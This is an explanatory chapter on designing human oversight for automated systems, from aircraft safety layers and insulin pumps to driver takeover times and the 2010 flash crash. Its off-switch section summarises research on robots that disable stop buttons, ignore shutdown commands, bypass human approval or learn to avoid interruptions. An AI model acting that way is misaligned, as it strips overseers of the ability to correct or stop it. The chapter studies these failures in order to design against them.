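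The totals also depend on what counts as a save. The Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22s as saved, while Lockheed Martin counts only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* (2022). In one of the disputed cases, the software sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the jet. The F-22 version uses a fixed minimum altitude instead of a terrain map, which makes it harder to tell whether the jet would have crashed.

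Even so, this is strong evidence for a safety layer. Flight recordings show what the aircraft was doing, and in a case like the student's there is little doubt that it would have crashed without the system. *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force article by Shapiro, adds that the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. But a count of saves leaves out unnecessary recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The ground is also an unusually easy hazard to handle, because its position is mapped and fixed, and no pilot intends to hit it.

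### Where the guarantee ends

A safety layer guarantees only what its designers specified, under the conditions they assumed. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of expert workshops, calls the lack of clear requirements for new kinds of autonomous systems a significant bottleneck and stresses that an assurance argument is useful only in the context it was made for. The braking calculation assumes that the obstacle stands still. If the designers assume instead that anyone on the pavement may step into the road, the car can hardly move on a busy street. Somebody has to decide which pedestrian behaviour the car must be ready for, and that is partly a decision about acceptable risk.

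Errors in the measurements or the model can also break the guarantee. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 66.7 metres to stop. If the layer still switches at 35.3 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 metres a second (51 km/h). On a dry road, if a sensor overestimates the distance by 3 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 6 metres a second. Designers can plan for the worst expected road and sensor, but then the car keeps twice the distance even on dry roads. Auto GCAS checks its own inputs and does not act if they have failed. This leaves the pilot without protection, but a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the system roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

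The safety layer is itself software that can fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex keeps a machine safe only if the backup controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. If the operating system crashes and stops both, the safety proof no longer applies.

Sometimes no command satisfies the barrier condition, so the designers need another rule for choosing the least harmful one. For example, if a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of the car, full braking after 0.1 seconds still leads to a collision at more than 15 metres a second. Two limits can also conflict, as when an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system that deals with the most critical danger first, even if the aircraft then crosses into the zone. That order seems right for most no-fly zones, but people have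 to choose and defend this ranking of harms.

Many ethical concerns do not fit this method because they cannot be described as regions of physical states. A care robot can lift a patient at a safe speed and force even if the patient has not agreed to be lifted. Engineers could add consent as a yes-or-no condition, but the robot would have to find out whether the patient had really agreed, and equations of motion cannot help with that. Fairness is harder still, since unfairness may only show up over many trips. A car could stay within its safe region on every journey and still give cyclists less room in one neighbourhood than in another.

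## Where can a person intervene, and will the system accept it?

A safety layer cannot tell whether a patient has agreed to be lifted. Somebody has to ask, and the robot has to wait for the answer. Designers therefore need to choose where to place oversight points and, if the system learns from experience, make sure it does not learn to avoid them.

### Scales of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, ranked the ways in which a person and a computer can share a decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the scale its best-known form, shortened here:

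| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program selects this |
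| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

A person is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 up, whether a person is still on the loop depends on whether anyone can still stop the action, which the scale does not specify.

A single number is also a poor description of a machine that does several things. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore set a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A delivery robot could gather and analyse camera images at level 10, while its decision to open the drug drawer stays at level 5. To choose the levels, they first consider how the automation would affect the people working with it, for example their workload and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

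Such scales spread widely. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation authority, includes a table of levels. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting" because it implies that more automation always means less human control. A surgical robot automates a great deal and also lets the surgeon cut more precisely. Shneiderman rates automation and human control separately, and accepts that some devices, such as airbags, need high automation and little human control because nobody could react in time. The criticism is fair when the scale is used to describe whole machines, but for any one decision the designer still has to settle whether the machine waits for a person.

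### Seven oversight points

For each oversight point, a designer needs to work out what the person must see, what they can do, and what happens if they do not answer:

| Oversight point | What the person must see | What they can do | If they do not answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits set beforehand | What the machine can do and where it will work | Forbid places, speeds or tasks | Cautious default limits apply |
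| Approval | The proposed action and the facts behind it | Approve, refuse or change it | The machine does not act |
| Timed veto | The planned action and the time left | Cancel it | The machine acts |
| Escalation | What the machine could not settle, and why | Supply the answer | The machine enters a fallback state |
| Handover | The state of the machine and its surroundings | Take over the controls | The machine enters a fallback state |
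| Stop button | Signs of danger, and the button | Stop the machine | The machine carries on |
| Later review | A log of what happened and why | Change settings, repair damage | The old settings stay in force |

Limits set beforehand matter most when nobody can intervene later. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that people cannot intervene once an autonomous weapon is in flight, and so places oversight in planning before a mission and evaluation after it. This claim is too strong for weapons that an operator can still override, but it holds for any machine that loses its data link. Limits can also restrict people. Shneiderman gives the example of a jet whose pilots cannot use the thrust reversers unless a gauge in the landing gear registers that the aircraft is on the ground.

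Requiring a person's approval before a system acts is safe only if it is safe for the system to do nothing while it waits. A drawer of morphine can stay locked until a nurse approves opening it, but a patient in anaphylactic shock needs adrenaline immediately, so a hospital might let staff open the adrenaline drawer without approval and review the log afterwards.

A timed veto suits actions that are easy to undo, such as a change of route. Because nobody may be at the screen, the robot could require a sign that someone has seen the message and, without one, treat the action as needing approval.

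The designer chooses a threshold for escalating a decision to a person. A robot might call a nurse whenever its software is less than 90% certain that the shape on the floor is not a person. A higher threshold catches more patients but interrupts nurses more often, and no threshold helps when the software is confidently wrong. Designers can also base escalation on risk. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) would let a system handle routine, low-risk tasks alone, require supervision at moderate risk, and leave the final decision to people in cases like surgery or the use of weapons. The two triggers work best together because a system can be quite certain about a dangerous action.

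A handover gives a person the whole task, not just one question to answer as in an escalation. The person needs time to learn where the machine is, what it was doing and which controls now work. The machine should keep control until the person confirms that they have taken over. Otherwise, each may briefly rely on the other to be in control.

A bystander can press a stop button without knowing what has gone wrong. But pressing it has to put the system in a safe state. A delivery robot can cut power to its motors, while a car on a motorway has to slow down and pull over, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land.

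Later review can reverse some kinds of damage, though not an injury. Shneiderman notes that after sudden crashes caused by trading software, market managers with adequate logs can often repair the losses. Review also lets the people in charge improve the other oversight points, for example when they see in a log that nurses have not refused any of the last thousand requests.

### Automated insulin delivery

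Devices that deliver insulin to people with type 1 diabetes combine most of these oversight points. People with the disease make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin is dangerous over hours and days, and too much can leave them unconscious. In a typical system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and a program adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. Most systems still involve the user at mealtimes, because injected insulin usually works more slowly than food raises blood sugar.

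| Function | Background insulin | Insulin for a meal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gather information | The sensor measures glucose | The user estimates the carbohydrates |
| Analyse | The program predicts glucose | The program calculates a dose |
| Decide | The program sets the rate | The user confirms the dose |
| Act | The pump delivers it | The pump delivers it |

An insulin pump's user and a clinician set limits beforehand, such as the target glucose and the largest single dose. Suppose the user needs one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and enters a meal of 60 grams. The program suggests 6 units, and the user confirms. If the user types 600 by mistake, the program calculates 60 units, but a maximum dose of 15 units prevents the pump from delivering that much. If the user never confirms the 6 units, the pump withholds the meal dose, though the program can partly compensate later by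 raising the background rate.

The program adjusts background insulin without the user's approval, because approving every change would mean up to 288 requests a day. The user can still watch and suspend delivery. When glucose falls too low, the pump can stop adding insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered, so it sounds an alarm and the person has to eat sugar. Some systems also alert a relative's phone in case the user is asleep.

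If the sensor fails, many pumps return to a preset background rate and leave the user to manage the rest, so the user needs to know when this fallback has begun. At the next appointment, the clinician can review weeks of data and change the settings. The user has a lot of control over the treatment as a whole, even though the program makes most of the individual decisions.

### What makes human control meaningful?

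A system can have all seven oversight points and still leave nobody in control. In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 made "meaningful human control" a central demand in the debate about autonomous weapons, but few people agreed on what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

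The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to behave differently if those reasons or the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs showed snow. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A robot that avoids patients only because their gowns are white would have the same fault.

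The reasons that guide the system can come from designers, legislators or others, so it does not have to do everything its operator wants. For example, an automated car should obey traffic law even if its passenger would prefer to ignore stop signs.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can go back to an earlier decision. For example, a drunk driver who can no longer drive safely is still responsible because they chose to drink before getting into the car.

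### Testing the "approve" button

A nurse might press "approve" whenever the delivery robot asks to open its drug drawer, without knowing what the robot has checked. If the patient is allergic to the drug, the nurse would still press the button, so the drawer stays shut only if the software checks for allergies itself. The robot would then respond to the allergy as a reason to keep the drawer shut, without any help from the nurse. If the software lacks that check, the robot fails the tracking condition even though a person has approved every release.

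The nurse does not satisfy the tracing condition either, but a hospital pharmacist who knows exactly what the robot checks and accepts responsibility for its use could. The robot might then be under meaningful human control even though its approval step is useless.

The danger is greater if the pharmacist expects the nurse to catch allergies while the nurse assumes the robot has already done so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap in the military, where programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The hospital could train the nurse and display the allergy record beside the button. Or it could remove the button, have the software check allergies and make the pharmacist responsible. Either would be better than a button that only makes it look as if someone has checked.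 Whether trained overseers notice errors is a separate, empirical question.

The two conditions leave open how much understanding is enough and whose reasons count. Meeting them also doesn't make a system good, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may meet both. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that the relevant reasons may not favour any single action. If two patients need the robot equally urgently but for different purposes, those reasons don't determine where it should go first, even if it responds to them perfectly. Verdiesen thinks the term "control" causes confusion because engineers, soldiers and lawyers mean different things by it, and prefers a wider notion of oversight that includes institutions. The conditions are still useful for finding faults, because a designer can change one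 fact, such as the allergy, and ask what in the system would respond to the change.

### The off-switch game

All of this assumes that the machine lets people intervene. A program can resist a stop button without having a survival instinct, a point the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a delivery robot selects whichever plan delivers the most parcels, a plan that disables the button may score higher than one that leaves it working, because the robot delivers nothing once it is switched off.

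Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot must maximise the outcome's value to the human, but it does not know that value exactly. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the robot calculates a 0.7 chance that an action is worth +10 to the human and a 0.3 chance that it is worth −20. If the human always knows which is true and decides correctly, the three choices have these expected values:

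- Act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- Switch off: 0
- Wait for the human: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is best because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. The robot gains 6 more by waiting than by acting at once, which is the expected harm that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse and is strictly better if the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible.

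Now let the human err with probability e in both directions, so that they sometimes block a good action and sometimes permit a bad one:

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

Waiting is better than acting when 7 − 13e is greater than 1, or when e is below about 0.46. So in this example, a human who is only slightly more accurate than chance is worth consulting.

Human error reduces the value of waiting less in the original model, because the human there makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the human allows an action worth U is 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β measures how erratic the human is. With β set to 10, the human allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 4.4.

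### When the robot is too sure

The argument for waiting depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot instead estimates a 0.99 chance of +10 and a 0.01 chance of −20, acting is worth 9.7. Waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the human's error rate, so it is better only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing from waiting even with a perfect human, and loses if the human makes any mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* proves this. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds, in a version where the human first signals a preference, that a robot with a fallible human leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

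A robot should sometimes ignore a person's attempt to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. However, software that overestimates its own competence would also ignore competent adults who try to switch it off.

Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be much less useful. In simulations, the robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The game also assumes that the button is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot with other sources might disable the button, learn more and then choose for itself. The game also has no penalty for waiting, although a delay on the road can kill someone.

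A programming error can produce false certainty. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot whose reward function has a sign error in one case out of ten. The error can turn a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54. The robot then ignores the human's instruction to shut down, because nothing the human does can correct the formula. This happens in only 5% of runs, but the losses outweigh everything the robot could gain in the others.

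Carey then makes the robot stop whenever it receives the instruction, regardless of what it calculates. The average result is positive again, and the design, much like a safety layer, needs only one small verified module to work. But the faulty version of the robot takes a route on which nobody can give the instruction if one is available.

One possible remedy is to reward the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Another is to give it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing, so that neither option is better for it. This fails if avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit, such as spare parts from the button itself. Carey concludes that uncertainty cannot replace a working shutdown button, since the button exists for cases in which the rest of the design has failed.

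*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general reason why such patches fail. It proves that if a machine can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward, no single reward can make it meet every standard criterion for accepting shutdown in every environment. The criteria include stopping on command and neither blocking the shutdown button nor pressing it. The paper proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the machine considers its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out dangerous actions. Designers would still have to write those safety rewards correctly.

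### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a software assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

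| | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a human with version 1.0 refuses because running the code has an average value of −1, while a human with version 2.0 agrees because the average is +2. Always asking is worth 1 on average. The best policy is to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75 but bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

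If the assistant could show the human which code it has, the human could choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2. An approval screen should therefore show the facts behind a proposal as well as the proposal. However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human somewhat more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, can make it optimal for the assistant to ask less often. Designers therefore cannot assume that adding information to the screen always strengthens oversight.

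### Learners that ignore interruptions

The off-switch game concerns a single decision, but a robot that learns by trial and error is stopped repeatedly and may learn to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then an operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it receives no reward. These interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners would rather have the boxes brought in.

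The solution is to keep interruptions out of what the robot learns about its task. Q-learning, a common learning method, already does this under certain conditions. It updates the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action, whether or not the robot takes that action. A related method, Sarsa, uses the next action that actually occurs. Suppose an action earns 1 and the best next action is worth 10, but the operator forces a stop worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two methods move their estimates towards these values:

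- Q-learning: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10
- Sarsa: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

A robot that uses Sarsa learns to avoid the place where the operator stopped it, while the interruption doesn't affect the estimate of a robot that uses Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning can eventually learn the best behaviour for the uninterrupted task, however often people interrupt it, and that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property.

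The proof requires that the robot can try every action often enough, so early in training, pressing the button must sometimes have no effect. The probability that the button works then rises towards 1. An unreliable button is acceptable in a simulator but not when a real robot is near a staircase. The result also assumes that the designers have specified the task's reward correctly.

The problem is harder when several robots learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that installing a switch is technically easy, and that the challenge is to train machines that do not learn to avoid it. A robot in a group could learn from its neighbours' interruptions as well as its own, and might, for instance, keep away from a corridor where operators often stop the others.

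The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls the Q-learning approach "ignorance" because the robot behaves as if nobody will interrupt it. In the off-switch game, the robot instead treats the human's decision as information about what the human wants. A robot that ignores interruptions has no reason to disable the button, but it also doesn't learn from being interrupted. So the warehouse robot will go out in the next shower too, and the operator will have to fetch it again unless someone adds a rule about rain.

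## How much time does a person need, and what does waiting cost?

An off switch protects people only if somebody can use it before the harm happens. On a motorway or in a stock market, a few seconds of waiting can do serious harm. The designer therefore has to estimate how long a person takes to respond and what happens in the meantime.

### From noticing to acting

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads the news on a phone. The car detects two crashed vehicles in its lane and sounds a request to take over. The driver has to notice the sound, look up, and work out how far away the wreck is and whether the next lane is free. After deciding whether to brake or change lanes, the driver still has to put the phone down and act.

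Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, divide the process in much the same way. Researchers can time some stages directly by recording when the driver's eyes return to the road, when the hands reach the wheel and when the driver first brakes or steers. Most studies report only the takeover time, which runs from the request or the appearance of the hazard until the driver first brakes or steers. Researchers can't observe understanding and deciding directly, so they have to infer them from what the driver does afterwards.

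### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, nearly all done in driving simulators, with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Those drivers could probably have reacted much faster but had no reason to hurry. When a single study compared a short warning with a long one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long one. Takeover time therefore depends on both how much time drivers need and how much they think they have.

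Other comparisons within studies show what else makes drivers slower or faster:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | 0.29 s slower |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
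| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of request come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain. Age made no consistent difference.

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that takeover times are usually skewed, with some drivers taking far longer than the rest. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and a tenth takes 9, their average is 2.7 seconds. A 2.7-second warning would be long enough for the nine but far too short for the tenth. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) makes the same point about the meta-analysis, whose averages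 hide the slowest drivers, the ones most likely to crash.

Two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise recommend much longer warnings. One concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds, and the other that 10 seconds seems adequate. Some cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars on real roads or tracks in situations they could not handle. One alerted the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. The paper calls 2.72 seconds the minimum for a safe takeover. That figure is an average and does not measure safety, but both cars' warnings are too short by any standard.

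Drivers on real roads may differ from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds. If those drivers were professional testers watching for trouble, ordinary owners would probably be slower. Response times are also harder to measure in everyday driving. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that many drivers take over without any request from the car, which leaves researchers no clear moment to measure from.

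### A fast response can be a blind one

A driver can take control before understanding the situation. In a simulator experiment, *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover* found that about 18% to 26% of participants who were busy with another task pressed the takeover key before they looked back at the road, so for a moment neither the automated system nor the driver was monitoring it. When an earlier alert had asked participants to monitor the road, fewer than 3% pressed the key before looking, and takeovers were generally faster.

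Drivers also take hold of the wheel much sooner than they get the car under control. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, the car drifted 1.5 metres off its line before it warned the driver. Drivers with nothing else to do had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds but needed 4.2 seconds to reach a safe position, and those who had been reading the news needed about 5 seconds. The largest drift was similar whatever the drivers had been doing, and distraction mainly affected them afterwards, while they were steering back.

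*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) helps to explain why the two can differ. It classes looking up and pressing the mode switch as immediate reactions and the takeover as a considered response, and finds that different factors best explain the speed of each. Liang and colleagues therefore count a takeover only when the driver turns the wheel or presses the brake beyond a small threshold, not when the driver puts a hand on the wheel. This is a better measure, but it also counts a swerve into an occupied lane as a takeover.

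A nurse can also approve the delivery robot's request without reading it. Having the nurse select the patient's name from a short list, instead of pressing an "approve" button, would take longer but give some evidence that the nurse had read the request.

### When is it worth asking?

If a machine has to wait for an answer, a designer can compare the harm that a person would prevent with the cost of the delay and of the person's own mistakes. The comparison needs seven quantities:

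- p: the probability that the machine's proposed action is wrong
- d: the share of wrong actions that the person catches
- L: the loss from a wrong action
- c: the cost of each second of delay
- T: the delay in seconds
- f: the share of correct actions that the person wrongly vetoes
- M: the cost of a wrong veto

Without a person, the expected loss is p·L. A person who catches a share d of the errors prevents p·d·L of it. Asking costs c·T for the delay, plus (1 − p)·f·M for vetoes of actions that were correct. The machine should therefore ask when:

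p·d·L > c·T + (1 − p)·f·M

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the machine is wrong 2% of the time, the person catches 70% of its errors, and each error causes a loss of 1,000. The person also vetoes 5% of correct actions, with a loss of 10 each time. Asking the person then prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 14, while wrong vetoes add an expected loss of 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.49. The net benefit before counting the delay is about 13.5. If each second of delay adds a loss of 1, the machine can wait up to 13.5 seconds before the delay outweighs the benefit. If each second adds a loss of 5, it can wait only 2.7 seconds.

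The person's accuracy matters as much as the machine's. If the reviewer approves almost everything and catches only 10% of errors, asking them prevents a loss of 2 instead of 14. If each second of delay adds a loss of 1, it is worth waiting at most 1.5 seconds for that reviewer.

Accuracy also depends on how long the person has to think, so a designer can't choose T and d separately. Suppose a reviewer would catch 30% of errors in 3 seconds, 70% in 10 seconds and 80% in 30 seconds. With a delay cost of 1 per second and the other numbers unchanged, the results are:

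| Time to review | Loss prevented | Delay and wrong vetoes | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 s | 6 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| 10 s | 14 | 10.49 | 3.51 |
| 30 s | 16 | 30.49 | −14.49 |

Ten seconds is the best of the three. If each second carried a penalty of 5, none of them would be worth the wait, and the designer would have to rely on a rule or a safety layer.

The machine can also refer only its doubtful decisions to a person. Suppose its software can identify the 5% of decisions most likely to be wrong, and 20% of those are wrong, compared with about 1% of the rest. If waiting costs 5 per second, it is worth waiting up to 28 seconds for a person's answer on the doubtful decisions but only 1.4 seconds on the others. Mistakes the software makes with high confidence would still go through without review.

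The rule treats every second of delay as equally harmful, which is often wrong. A delivery robot with 25 minutes to deliver a specimen loses almost nothing by waiting one minute, but the same wait is very harmful if only 30 seconds remain. For a car approaching a wreck, the harm from waiting rises sharply once the car passes the last point where it can brake in time.

The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. The CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets, warned in 2013 that trading firms have an incentive to cut back risk controls because the controls slow their orders. A firm that pays for every delay but only part of the damage from its errors will ask for human approval too rarely. Some approvals should not depend on this calculation at all. A care robot should ask a patient before lifting them, regardless of the delay, because the patient has a right to refuse.

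### How many decisions can people check?

Even when each decision is worth referring to a person, a designer still needs enough people to review them all. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions an hour and escalates 5% of them, and each review takes 30 seconds. The 500 reviews would require 15,000 seconds of work every hour. One person has 3,600 seconds in an hour, so more than four people would have to review without pause.

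Five reviewers can handle the average load, but some requests will have to wait because they arrive unevenly. If requests arrive at random and review times vary around 30 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 22 seconds with five reviewers and about 5 seconds with six. The wait counts toward T, so a decision worth reviewing in 30 seconds may not be worth reviewing if it takes 52. Reviewers who see a growing queue may also hurry, which lowers d.

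Supervising vehicles raises a similar problem, since each one needs attention only some of the time. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called the number of robots that one person can handle "fan-out". A simple estimate uses the time a robot can safely work alone and the time a person then needs to help it:

Fan-out = (time alone + time for help) / time for help

A delivery robot that works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 10. But if the operator first needs 30 seconds to work out where the robot is and what it was doing, the fan-out falls to 10.5 / 1.5 = 7. Both figures assume that no two robots need help at once.

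In a 2008 study with simulated drones, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell found that the predicted number one person could control fell by up to 67% when they included the time that drones spend waiting for the operator. The main cause was that operators did not realise a drone needed them. There is therefore no general answer to how many drones or cars one person can supervise. An operator might manage dozens of robots that can stop safely and wait in a corridor, but very few aircraft that might need help within seconds.

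### Ways to gain time

Slowing down is often the simplest way to give a person more time. Consider again a car that can brake at 6 m/s² and detects an obstacle 100 metres ahead. At 20 metres a second, it has to start braking 33.3 metres before the obstacle, so the driver has 3.3 seconds to respond. At 10 metres a second, it needs only 8.3 metres to brake, so the driver has 9.2 seconds, almost three times as long. Liang and colleagues describe cars that start to slow down when they ask the driver to take over, though braking on a fast road can surprise the drivers behind.

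A car can also warn the driver earlier. Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive warning time, equal to the car's prediction of how long this driver will need to take over plus a buffer. A driver holding a phone would get more time than one watching the road. But drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. The car also has to detect the problem early enough to give the warning. At 130 km/h, a ten-second warning means detecting an obstacle about 360 metres away.

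People can make some decisions before the machine starts, and a limit set in advance takes almost no time to apply. A hospital can approve a list of corridors where the robot may travel without further approval, and a trading firm can set the largest position its software may build up. According to the CFTC, human control in automated trading has moved "upstream" to the design of the system and "downstream" to managing it, because software has to check orders as fast as other software sends them.

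A fallback state gives people more time to respond only if the machine can stay in it safely. A robot parked at the side of a corridor can usually wait ten minutes for help. The pilot of a diving jet doesn't have that long, so automatic ground collision avoidance has to complete the recovery by itself.

When an action is reversible, a person can review the decision after the machine has acted. A hospital could let software reschedule routine deliveries at once and give staff an hour to restore the old schedule. The time limit matters because other people soon start to rely on the new schedule, and undoing it then disrupts their plans.

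### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what became known as the flash crash. The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated it. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their report.

At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size by the same investor, done partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

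High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them. Volume rose, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Very few other buyers were left, and the price fell by 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the contract rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in the next three minutes.

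It is impossible to be sure that the pause caused the recovery, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without it. But the timing is striking, and the pause plausibly helped by interrupting a loop in which sales produced more sales. The original program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

Five seconds is far too short for a person to work out why a market is falling. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) concluded that the five-second pause in trading had worked because it gave other electronic orders time to arrive. The committee worried that the pause might not be enough if bad news had caused the fall, and suggested a second, longer pause if the first fails to attract buyers.

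Individual shares took much longer to recover. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the prices were real, how much their firms had already lost and whether some disaster had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Prices returned to normal by about 3 p.m., roughly 15 minutes after the five-second pause.

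Stopping was a sensible fallback for each firm, but many firms stopped at once, which removed buyers when the market most needed them. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Designers of robots and cars could face the same problem. Pulling over is safe for one self-driving car that has lost its data link, but if a hundred did so together, they could block a city's ambulances.

The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The cancellations repaired some of the damage, but the possibility of them had made matters worse during the crash. Firms did not know which trades would stand, and some feared being left with shares they had meant to sell. The advisory committee therefore supported clearer rules on which trades exchanges would cancel.

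After the crash, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares, but the committee found that a single mistaken trade could trigger one and stop trading even when there were buyers. In 2013, exchanges added price bands. If a share's price reaches the edge of its band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Other programs have those 15 seconds to correct the price, and people get time to look only if the programs fail.

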